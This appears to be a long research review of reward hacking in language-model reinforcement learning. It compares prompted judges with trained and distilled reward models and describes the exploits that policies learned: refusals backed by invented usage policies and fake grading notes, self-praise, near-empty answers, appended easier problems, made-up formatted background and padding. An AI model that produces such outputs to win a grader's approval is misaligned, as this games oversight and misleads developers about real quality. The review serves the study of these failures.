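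So gpt-oss-120b is a reliable gold measure only when its scores fall as the training reward rises. In that case the policy is almost certainly hacking, and the result for discriminative graders stands. When its scores rise, the policy may have improved or may have learned to exploit its errors. The experiment actually measures how closely each grader reproduces gpt-oss-120b's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

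Neither a more specific prompt nor a different judge fixed the problem. The judge's prompt already contained a rule to give very poor marks to outputs crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote it to target the refusals specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still accepted them. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 is the judge and compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

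Using the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, as a prompted judge during training would not have removed the weakness, because it would also have given the refusals a high reward. Liu and colleagues never trained a policy on gpt-oss-120b's own scores, so how soon a policy would find the weakness that way is unknown. The other two policies did not reach the Llama policy's level even with the same reasoning judges, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

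With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the hacking did show up in the gold scores from gpt-oss-120b. These scores peaked higher than with the discriminative grader of the same size, then fell less severely as training went on. A judge this small probably didn't imitate gpt-oss-120b closely enough and kept exploitable errors of its own. The training reward also rose more slowly than it did against the discriminative grader, which suggests that reasoning delayed the exploitation somewhat.

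### What did the copied reasoning contribute?

Liu and colleagues varied the graders to find out why the reasoning judges produced such different curves. The table shows each grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary outputs, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Grader | Text before the score | Agreement | Gold measure during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
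| 14B discriminative | None | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B discriminative, given written criteria | None | 89.7 | Same pattern of hacking |
| 4B reasoning, copied from gpt-oss-120b | Long | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, copied | About 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, copied at medium effort | About 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high |
| 8B reasoning, copied at low effort | About 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe hacking |
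| 4B reasoning, not copied | Its own reasoning | 85.1 | Same pattern of hacking |
| 8B reasoning, not copied | Its own reasoning | 86.0 | Same pattern of hacking |

Agreement on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to whether policies will hack a grader in training. The 14-billion-parameter discriminative grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies still hacked the discriminative grader in a way that gpt-oss-120b could detect.

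The judges in the last two rows reasoned before scoring, but they had learned to do so by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores, and never saw its reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, this lowered agreement by less than one point, yet policies hacked these judges much as they had hacked the discriminative graders. So reasoning before scoring is not enough to protect a trained grader.

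Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge needs access to the gold measure's reasoning. This access probably removes some easily exploited errors, because otherwise the policies would have used them and their gold scores would have fallen. It also seems to pass on gpt-oss-120b's tendency to accept an invented rule, because the Llama policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b without receiving any training scores from it.

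Giving the 14-billion-parameter discriminative grader written criteria did not stop policies from hacking it, even though its agreement rose slightly above that of the best reasoning judge. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write the criteria for each request, and gave them to the grader both during its training and when it graded the policy.

To test reasoning effort, the researchers trained judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. The low-effort judge was exploited sooner and more severely than the medium-effort one. Policies trained against it reached high training rewards earlier, and their gold scores suffered more. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, 125,000 against about 165,000, because the researchers dropped those where quick reasoning led gpt-oss-120b to a different decision.

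The last variation replaced scores with comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter judge compared every output with the others for the same prompt, and each output's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This made training about six times as slow, so the researchers ran it only with the Llama policy. The discriminative version again led to severe hacking. The policy trained against the reasoning version also learned to fool the judge. It beat the baselines on Arena-Hard convincingly, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly level with OpenAI's o3. The exploit learned from single scores had reached only 39.1% on hard prompts.

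### A prompted judge in the same experiment

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B as the grader without training it on gpt-oss-120b's labels. It reasoned before scoring, and it was the only prompted judge in the study to supply a training reward. The policies' scores from this grader soon rose, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

This failure differs from that of the distilled graders. The training reward diverged from the gold measure early, with no initial period of substantial progress, which roughly matches what the account of judges as persuadable readers predicts. But Liu and colleagues do not report a collapse like the ones they saw with discriminative graders. Some of the gap between the training reward and the gold measure may not be exploitation. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model may reward qualities that gpt-oss-120b gives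 no weight to, and a policy that learned to provide them would show the same curves without exploiting anything.

Optimizing against the discriminative graders first brings gains on the gold measure and later leads to severe hacking, so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there would benefit from using them. Optimizing against the prompted judge brings little gain at any point.

The comparison also changes more than one thing. Only the prompted judge reasoned, and the discriminative graders' labels came from gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model than Qwen3-4B. The discriminative graders' advantage early in training may come more from gpt-oss-120b's judgement than from distillation.

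### A study with the opposite ranking

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that in creative writing, graders that answer directly usually did better than graders that reason. For a gold measure, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to predict, without reasoning, which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was correct for 79% of held-out pairs. They then had it label more than 20,000 pairs of stories and trained Qwen3 graders of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the labels.

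The policies were trained with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the grader picks the better one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The grader sees each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts cancel out, the algorithm discards the pair.

At every size, reasoning graders agreed with the gold measure more often than discriminative graders did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the discriminative grader reached a higher peak on the gold measure.

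The writing study conflicts less with Liu and colleagues than it appears to. Its gold measure produced no reasoning, so the smaller graders had none to copy and learned to reason through GRPO alone. They resemble the judges in the last two rows of the table, which policies also hacked. Both studies suggest that reasoning gives a grader little protection against exploitation if the grader developed it only by being right about ordinary outputs.

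In both studies, the graders that generally did best were built most like the gold measure. The gold measure of Liu and colleagues reasons, and the best graders copied its reasoning, while that of Raychev and colleagues answers directly, as did the graders that usually did best. These graders may have shared more of the gold measure's errors, which would inflate the gold scores of policies trained against them. This is a conjecture, but Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the gold measure they chose, and a limited follow-up with another trained judge was inconclusive.

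They also compared prompted and trained graders, using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for both the graders and the policy. The gold measure's comparisons gave each policy an Elo rating, which rises as the policy wins more often. Among graders that answered directly, the trained one was better throughout, and its policy peaked at 961, while the prompted judge's policy peaked at 476. Among graders that reasoned, the trained grader's policy climbed to 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the prompted judge's policy stood at 542.

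So training the grader helped a great deal in both cases, but in one of them the advantage disappeared during the run. That fall looks like reward hacking of a trained grader. But the prompted judges were weak to begin with. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the gold measure on only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% after training. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy optimized against the prompted judge avoided a steep fall partly because it had never scored very high.

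### A scalar reward model against a pairwise critic

Neither study used a standard reward model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, but *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did. The team, at Alibaba, trained Qwen3-32B-Base to write, mostly in Chinese, against two graders. One was a scalar reward model, which reads a single text and outputs a number. The team fitted it to about 200,000 of the company's own preference pairs. The other was a generative grader, also built on Qwen3-32B-Base, which reads two texts, writes criteria and a critique, and then scores both. It learned the format from about 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and improved through reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 of the writing pairs. Both graders were trained, so the experiment has no prompted judge.

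The policy trained against the scalar model began producing gibberish early in training. Its outputs were also longer and contained much more text explaining how well they met the request.

| Policy | Mean response length | Mean length of self-justification | Score on in-house test | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the scalar model | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained against the pairwise critic | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 | 8.29 |

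Self-justification made up 22% of the text from the scalar model's policy and about 4% of the text from the pairwise critic's. The scalar model's policy wrote outputs that were 580 units longer, and self-justification accounts for about 360 of those units, so the policy also padded the rest of its writing. An in-house model that had learned to write from examples, and had not been trained against either grader, averaged 1,251 units, including 125 of self-justification. The pairwise critic's policy produced less self-justification than this model did.

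The last two columns rank the policies differently. The gibberish-prone policy scored higher than any other model in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as its critic. The in-house test uses a separate reward model trained on annotated answers to the test questions, and Jia and colleagues found that its scores tracked human judgements well. The WritingBench result is another case of hacked outputs getting undeservedly high scores from an automatic judge that wasn't used in training.

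Accuracy again failed to predict robustness. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the scalar model, which was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time on two in-house sets of writing preferences. The pairwise critic was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, was right 53.0% and 46.8% of the time.

It is hard to tell which feature of the critic helped, because it differed from the scalar model in several ways besides the written critique, and any of them could account for part of the result. The scalar model scored each output alone and trained the policy through GRPO. The critic compared outputs, and because comparisons don't fit GRPO easily, Jia and colleagues devised another algorithm for it. The algorithm picks one output from the group at random, compares the others with it, and gives each output +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. If the results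 are too one-sided, it discards the whole group. An output that wins by a wide margin earns no more than one that barely wins, which removes much of the incentive to push a trick further. Discarding one-sided groups may also remove some of the updates in which a superficial feature decides the outcome. The two graders also learned from different amounts of data.

The starting policy mattered too. The dramatic failure occurred in a policy that started from a base model and learned to write only from the grader. When the researchers started from their in-house model, which could already write, the gap on the in-house test shrank from 1.01 points to 0.24. Human evaluators compared the two resulting policies on 166 requests and called 120 ties. They preferred the policy trained with the critic 28 times and the one trained with the scalar model 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to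 chance.

Later work has largely assumed that pairwise critics have an advantage. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *UniCreative* that comparing texts reduces reward hacking such as verbosity, but they did not test this by training a policy against a scalar model. They added a length penalty to their own method after observing that policies often drift into writing too much on short tasks and too little on long ones.

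### Prompted judges against off-the-shelf reward models

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to the choice that developers face. As part of their work on reinforcement learning with a reasoning language model as the grader, which they call RLLM, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 1,000 chat prompts against several graders. The prompted judge was the same Qwen3-1.7B model, which compared the policy's outputs in pairs. The alternatives were two 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models that other teams had trained.

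The table shows each policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, and on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1.

| Grader | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 39.2 | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene-RM-8B, scalar | 42.6 | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 47.2 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
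| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 49.2 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found that a small prompted judge matched or beat much larger reward models on everything except creative writing, but they did not measure exploitation. They describe scalar models as prone to reward hacking, yet for these models they report only benchmark results and do not track the training reward against a gold measure. A low benchmark result could mean that the policy exploited the grader or that the policy learned little from it.

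Athene's figures give slight evidence of exploitation. Its policy gained 3.4 points on AlpacaEval, but only 0.5 after the adjustment for length, and it did worse on hard prompts. Most of the AlpacaEval gain may have come from writing longer answers. The prompted judge's policy gained 10.0 points before the adjustment and 6.4 after it, so length explains part of that gain too. High scores from GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard can't rule out exploitation of the prompted judge, since the Llama policy of Liu and colleagues earned such scores on the same benchmark with refusals.

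Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the policy on mathematics with graders that saw no reference answers, then tested it on five competitions that have answer keys. The starting policy averaged 35.2%. Training against Athene lowered this to 29.8%, and the best scalar model raised it only to 36.1%. Prompted judges raised it to 38.8% with Qwen3-1.7B and 41.9% with Qwen3-32B. But a prompted Llama-3.1-8B raised it only to 35.7%, so a judge that reasons in words isn't always better than a scalar model.

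Training the 32-billion-parameter judge helped only when it learned from the policy's own early outputs, which raised the policy's average to 43.4%. When the judge learned from other models' outputs, the policy averaged 41.1% or 40.4%, slightly less than with the same judge prompted but not trained. The differences are small and the competitions short, but the results are consistent with the staleness argument, which emphasizes the match between a grader's training data and the policy's outputs. They also suggest that Liu and colleagues may have put their trained graders at a disadvantage by training them only on other models' outputs.

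### How close has anyone come to a matched comparison?

The decisive experiment would be to train the same policy twice, once against a prompted judge and once against a reward model distilled from that judge, and track both runs with an independent gold measure. No one appears to have published this experiment as of early December 2026. In open-ended chat, the gold measure would probably have to include human ratings of the outputs, because automatic judges have often missed the hacking.

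Lee and colleagues' work on summaries has the most closely matched comparison of a prompted judge and a distilled reward model. But they had people rate only the finished policies, so we can't tell from those ratings when either grader began to fail.

The mathematics runs of Aggarwal and colleagues also come close to comparing a prompted judge with one distilled from it. One grader was a prompted gpt-oss-120b, and another was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's labels. The policy averaged 41.3% with the prompted judge and 43.4% with the trained one, so distillation did no visible harm. However, the trained judge reasoned before its verdict, unlike an ordinary reward model, and had learned from the policy's own outputs. Its labels were also probably better than the verdicts gpt-oss-120b gave during training, because the labelled problems came from collections with reference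 answers.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) instead used the same underlying model for both kinds of grader. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one run, they prompted Qwen to say whether an answer was correct and read the probabilities of the options. In the other, they attached a trained output layer that produced a probability directly. Neither grader wrote any reasoning or saw the answer key, which served as the gold measure.

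The trained layer's probabilities on the policy's own outputs were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the prompted judge's. The gap between the layer's rewards and the truth stayed stable, with no sign of hacking, and the policy scored about 77% on a standard test, level with a policy trained on the answer key. But the layer had learned from general decision-making tasks, not from the prompted judge's verdicts, so it was not a distilled model. The runs were also short, at 100 steps and 25,600 outputs each. Hong and colleagues' discriminative grader, also in mathematics, had looked sound for that long before its policy began to exploit it at around step 120.

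## What do policies learn to write to win a judge's approval?

Reading the outputs that exploit a grader helps explain why it failed. Policies have beaten prompted judges with text that would persuade nobody, and some of the text that has beaten reward models looks like persuasion. These results fit poorly with the expectation that outputs that beat judges will contain appeals to a reader, because judges can be persuaded, and that outputs that exploit a stale reward model will look odd. Several teams have described such outputs, though often with only a few examples and a rough count.

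### Praise, false verdicts and invented rules

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on creative writing and other open-ended tasks. Critic models scored each output against a rubric, a list of written criteria. In early runs the reward rose sharply without real improvement, so the researchers examined the outputs with unusually high scores. The policy had learned to open by complimenting the user's question and to praise its own answer, for example by noting that it was well structured. The researchers don't say how often this happened, but they built a filter that gives a score of zero to any output that does either.

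The compliment and the self-praise probably work in different ways. A compliment to the user makes no claim about the answer, so it may help only because the judge's criteria or training favour a warm tone. Self-praise makes a claim about the answer's quality, which is what the judge has to assess.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured self-praise in a policy trained on science questions. A prompted Qwen3-32B judged each output against a rubric, marking each criterion true or false without an explanation. By step 600, 75.2% of the outputs contained phrases about the rubric or their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers then told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone and had it regrade those outputs. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its reward seems to have come from the claims. The new instruction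 may also have made the judge stricter in general, which would make this estimate too high.

One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The policy described a derivation that it had not written, and said that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy that had written out actual formulas.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang, Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy on answers by a larger model, which they had told to maximise the rubric score. They suspect that some of those answers already claimed to meet the criteria and that reinforcement learning amplified the claims. The other policy had instead learned to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions on text that the policy itself had written, and only 1.7% of its outputs contained such claims. When the researchers dropped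 the instruction to maximise the score in a further run, the policy learned to write outlines of answers, and the judge gave credit for content that the outlines only mentioned. Removing one kind of exploit from the starting data may therefore just lead the policy to learn another.

Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, which refused requests and scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, also used self-praise as part of a more elaborate exploit. After each refusal, the policy wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, followed by a remark in the style of a grading note that called the refusal correct. It then made up a usage policy that forbade the particular request and added more assurances that the refusal was right.

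All of this was inside the output to be graded. The judge's prompt marked where the output began and ended, and instructed the judge to treat everything in between as the output. Even so, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real. In its reasoning about a refused essay, it said that the policy disallowed the essay, that the refusal was appropriate, and that there was no adversarial content.

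Unlike flattery, an invented rule changes what counts as a good answer. If the rule were real, a refusal would deserve a high mark. The judge wrongly accepted a rule from the text it was grading, when only the developer should set rules.

The policy trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs learned a related trick. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and that a competing answer could meet only by chance. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, tended to treat these as the user's own. Before the benchmark's adjustment for style, this policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, while the refusing policy scored 85.6% and 34.4%. Invented requirements may work more widely because they make any competing answer look worse, whereas a refusal to solve a programming problem still has to beat a solution.

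The refusing policy's scores rose sharply only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, later than expected if persuasion only exploited a weakness present from the start. A policy takes much longer to assemble an exploit with several parts that support each other than to discover that a compliment works.

### Empty answers and easier questions

A policy can also exploit a judge without making any claim. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports discovering this when a training run collapsed. The judge was a prompted Qwen2.5-72B with access to a reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that normally introduce a solution, such as "Solution". Its outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its KL distance surged.

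The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on a range of graders. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each grader accepted on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Training for grading | Average of ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | None | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 51.4 | 70.5 |
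| GPT-4o | None | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| Claude 4 | None | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Omni-Judge | Fine-tuned | 19.6 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | Fine-tuned | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Multi-sub RM matters most for the choice between judges and distilled models. Other researchers had built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on about 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that failed as a judge in the collapsed run. Multi-sub RM accepted almost none of the near-empty answers, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted half. The distilled model apparently did not pick up this weakness, probably because its training answers came from a model attempting the questions, so few were empty and it had little training in accepting them.

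This result has limits. On a second set of questions, the distilled grader still accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The two graders also used different prompts. The test covers only ten fixed answers, whereas a policy in training searches for any answer the grader will accept. Resistance can also vary between question sets. General-Verifier rejected most of the phrases in the table's test but accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems.

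A policy can also win approval by solving a different problem from the one it was given. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three mathematics graders from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using solutions that a prompted Qwen3-32B had labelled without an answer key. The first grader gave only a final yes or no, the second also judged every step before its verdict, and the third also wrote out reasons for each judgement. The 7-billion-parameter policies trained against these graders all learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and its solution. The graders judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while the policies' accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

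The three graders shared a starting model and a source of labels, so comparing them is a fairly good test of whether writing before a verdict protects a grader. Here, writing first made graders easier to exploit. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps against the two graders that judged each step of a solution, but not until about training step 400 against the verdict-only grader. Perhaps a grader that works through a text in order is influenced more by the last solution it checks.

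The ranking reversed once the researchers required exactly one final answer with nothing after it. The policy trained with the grader that wrote reasons then averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the verdict-only grader. On six benchmarks, it also beat a policy trained on the answer key, by 47.4% to 43.9%. Written reasoning seems to have made the grader better at judging a single solution but easier to mislead with a second one.

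Some policies in the same study exploited the reward formula instead of the grader's judgement. One formula gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps that the grader marked correct:

reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

Under this formula, policies split simple operations into many steps. The solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. The extra steps dilute mistakes, since one mistake leaves 94.7% of the steps correct in a 19-step solution but 97.4% in a 39-step one. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy packed whole solutions into a single step. Both problems would also occur with a prompted judge, because they come from how developers combined the scores.

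### Wrong answers that look right

Formatting can make an answer look researched. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained to answer factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. A prompted GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections of made-up background.

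Su checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of them, but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. GPT-4o gave more than 95% of the answers the same grade in all five repeated runs, so its errors were consistent.

To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. This raised acceptance by 7 to 13 percentage points. The untrained policy's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, still well below the exploiting policy's 31.3%. The exploiting policy's invented background, which supported the wrong answer, probably accounts for some of the difference.

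This happened in only one of the 12 runs that used GPT-4o as a judge. The other four of the 16 runs used a purely mathematical reward. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and did not see the problem again, but an exploit this rare might easily not have appeared again under the old prompt either.

Some policies win a judge's approval without any trick. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, then prompted the same models to judge which of their own answers were correct, without an answer key. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train each model toward the answers it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the models answer in a format that suppressed their reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy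 stayed at about 20%.

The policy's wrong answers became more convincing during training. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of them after training, compared with 65% before. The policy and the judge were the same model, so training could also have made the judge more lenient, but it could not have changed the frozen copy. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, with no added decoration, and had mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate stayed flat.

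The wrong answers also fooled models not used in the training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% after it, and Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%. Even a panel that required unanimous approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The judge could solve many of the problems it misjudged. When Zhou asked it to recompute the answer while looking at the policy's solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Seeing a plausible solution evidently made the judge more likely to agree with it.

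Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy. If a is the accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and the gap after training was about 74. When the model could reason freely and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was 9 points. The limit does not depend on how developers made the grader, so it also applies to a distilled reward model that accepts or rejects answers. With either kind of grader, fluent wrong answers are mainly a danger on tasks where the policy is usually wrong.

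### Length and surplus explanation

Researchers most often report that policies trained against scalar reward models write too much and explain too much, as the policy in the *Writing-Zero* experiment did. Prompted judges can encourage the same habits, especially when they grade against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy before and after training with a rubric-based judge. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

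The judge may have applied the rubric correctly here. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria for including something in the answer, so an extra sentence could easily gain points and seldom lost any. For example, a standard caution to consult a doctor could satisfy a safety criterion without addressing the patient's situation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this hacking the rubric rather than the verifier, and a better judge with the same rubric would not prevent it.

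A scalar reward model has no rubric, but it can learn a similar preference from its data. If the people or models that labelled the pairs tended to prefer thorough answers, length predicts the label, and the reward model will reward length even when the extra text is worthless.

A sentence in which a response justifies itself could exploit a judge because of what it claims and a scalar reward model because of the texts it resembles.

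### Which patterns need a grader that understands language?

The table sorts the patterns by the graders they exploited in the training runs described so far. Graders in the middle column reply in words, even if only "yes" or "no", and those in the last column output only numbers.

| Pattern | Graders that reply in words | Graders that output only numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Prompted Qwen3-32B | Scalar model in *Writing-Zero* |
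| Invented rules or requirements | Trained reasoning judges | No example |
| Near-empty or meaningless text | Prompted Qwen2.5-72B; fine-tuned 1.5B judge | Scalar model in *Writing-Zero* (gibberish) |
| Appended easier problem | Trained graders in *ScalePRM* | No example |
| Formatting and made-up background | Prompted GPT-4o | No example |
| Fluent wrong solutions | Prompted Qwen3 models | Process reward model in *VeriGate* |
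| Excess length | Judges using rubrics | Scalar model in *Writing-Zero* |

Invented rules and requirements are the exploit most likely to require a grader that understands language, because they work by changing how the grader interprets the task it is assessing. A reward model that outputs only a number could still overrate such text if it resembled refusals that won comparisons in the training data. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the invented rule so that it permits the request and leaving the rest of the output unchanged. A grader that follows the meaning should then give the refusal a lower score, while one that responds to the style should hardly change its score.

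The gaps in the last column are weak evidence that graders that output only a number are immune. Liu and colleagues describe in detail only the outputs that exploited their reasoning judges, not those that exploited their discriminative graders. Headings and bullet points could plausibly raise a scalar reward model's scores as well, since it would learn to favour them from any preference data in which formatted answers usually won. An appended problem might raise them too, if the model scores the quality of the mathematics without checking that it answers the question.

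Static tests don't show whether persuasion works only on graders that reason, either. In the mathematics experiments, xVerify resisted fake system messages far better than the fine-tuned reasoning judge did, but it resisted meaningless text just as well. Its training therefore seems to have made it resistant to bad answers in general.

The patterns that look most like persuasion are the easiest to catch. Wang, Shi and colleagues found self-praise by searching for phrases, and anyone who reads a few of the Llama policy's refusals can see that something is wrong. A fluent solution with an arithmetic mistake contains no phrase to search for, and it can earn an undeserved high score from both prompted judges and trained reward models. Without an answer key, a developer has to solve the problem again to find the mistake.

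## What determines how soon a policy finds a weakness?

A policy may exploit a different weakness from the one a grader shows most clearly in tests. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, the fine-tuned judge was most easily fooled by claims of authority, but the policy learned to submit "{" and random characters. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy produces, so how soon hacking starts depends on what the policy tends to produce as well as on the grader's errors.

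### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a number that developers can calculate before training. They call it exposure, and it is the number of rewards per training step that a trick can be expected to earn:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that consist of the trick. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the grader accepts the trick as correct.

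Suppose a step has 256 outputs. A trick that the policy produces 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step on average (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). A trick that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first trick earns more than twice as many rewards, even though the second would look like the more serious weakness in a test of the grader alone.

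Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps against seven graders, four of them prompted models and three of them trained graders. Each grader was given the answer key. The researchers measured how often each grader accepted 14 kinds of trick on 471 problems.

By itself, the policy produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so even a grader that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore seeded the tricks before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with tricks. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the tricks' shares of the examples, so that each trick made up 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

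Three of the 36 main runs were controls without seeding. The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 33 seeded runs and in none of the controls. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. Doubling it about halved the number of steps before onset, as we would expect if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to learn a trick. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset.

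### When the two factors disagree

Six further runs tested the formula more directly. The researchers seeded only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which exposure predicted one trick and one of exposure's two factors, taken alone, predicted the other. The table shows one run for each pair. Both graders were prompted models.

| Grader | Seeded trick | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset |
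|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Explanation without an answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Explanation without an answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

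In all six runs, the policy exploited the trick with the higher exposure first. It did so at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the formula predicted the order of the tricks better than their timing.

Exposure can't predict the outcome of the second pair in the table, where "Thought process:" took hold ten steps after "{" but had replaced it by the end of training. Early on, GRPO compares a trick mostly with honest attempts, many of which the grader rejects. Once the first trick fills most of each group, a second can displace it only if the grader accepts it more often. So exposure determines which trick the policy exploits first, but the false-positive rate probably has more influence on which one it ends up using.

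In another four runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one trick throughout training. Exposure correctly predicted the first trick exploited in three of these runs. Blocking the trick that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed the onset of exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy found another trick.

### Why did exploitation occur only on hard prompts?

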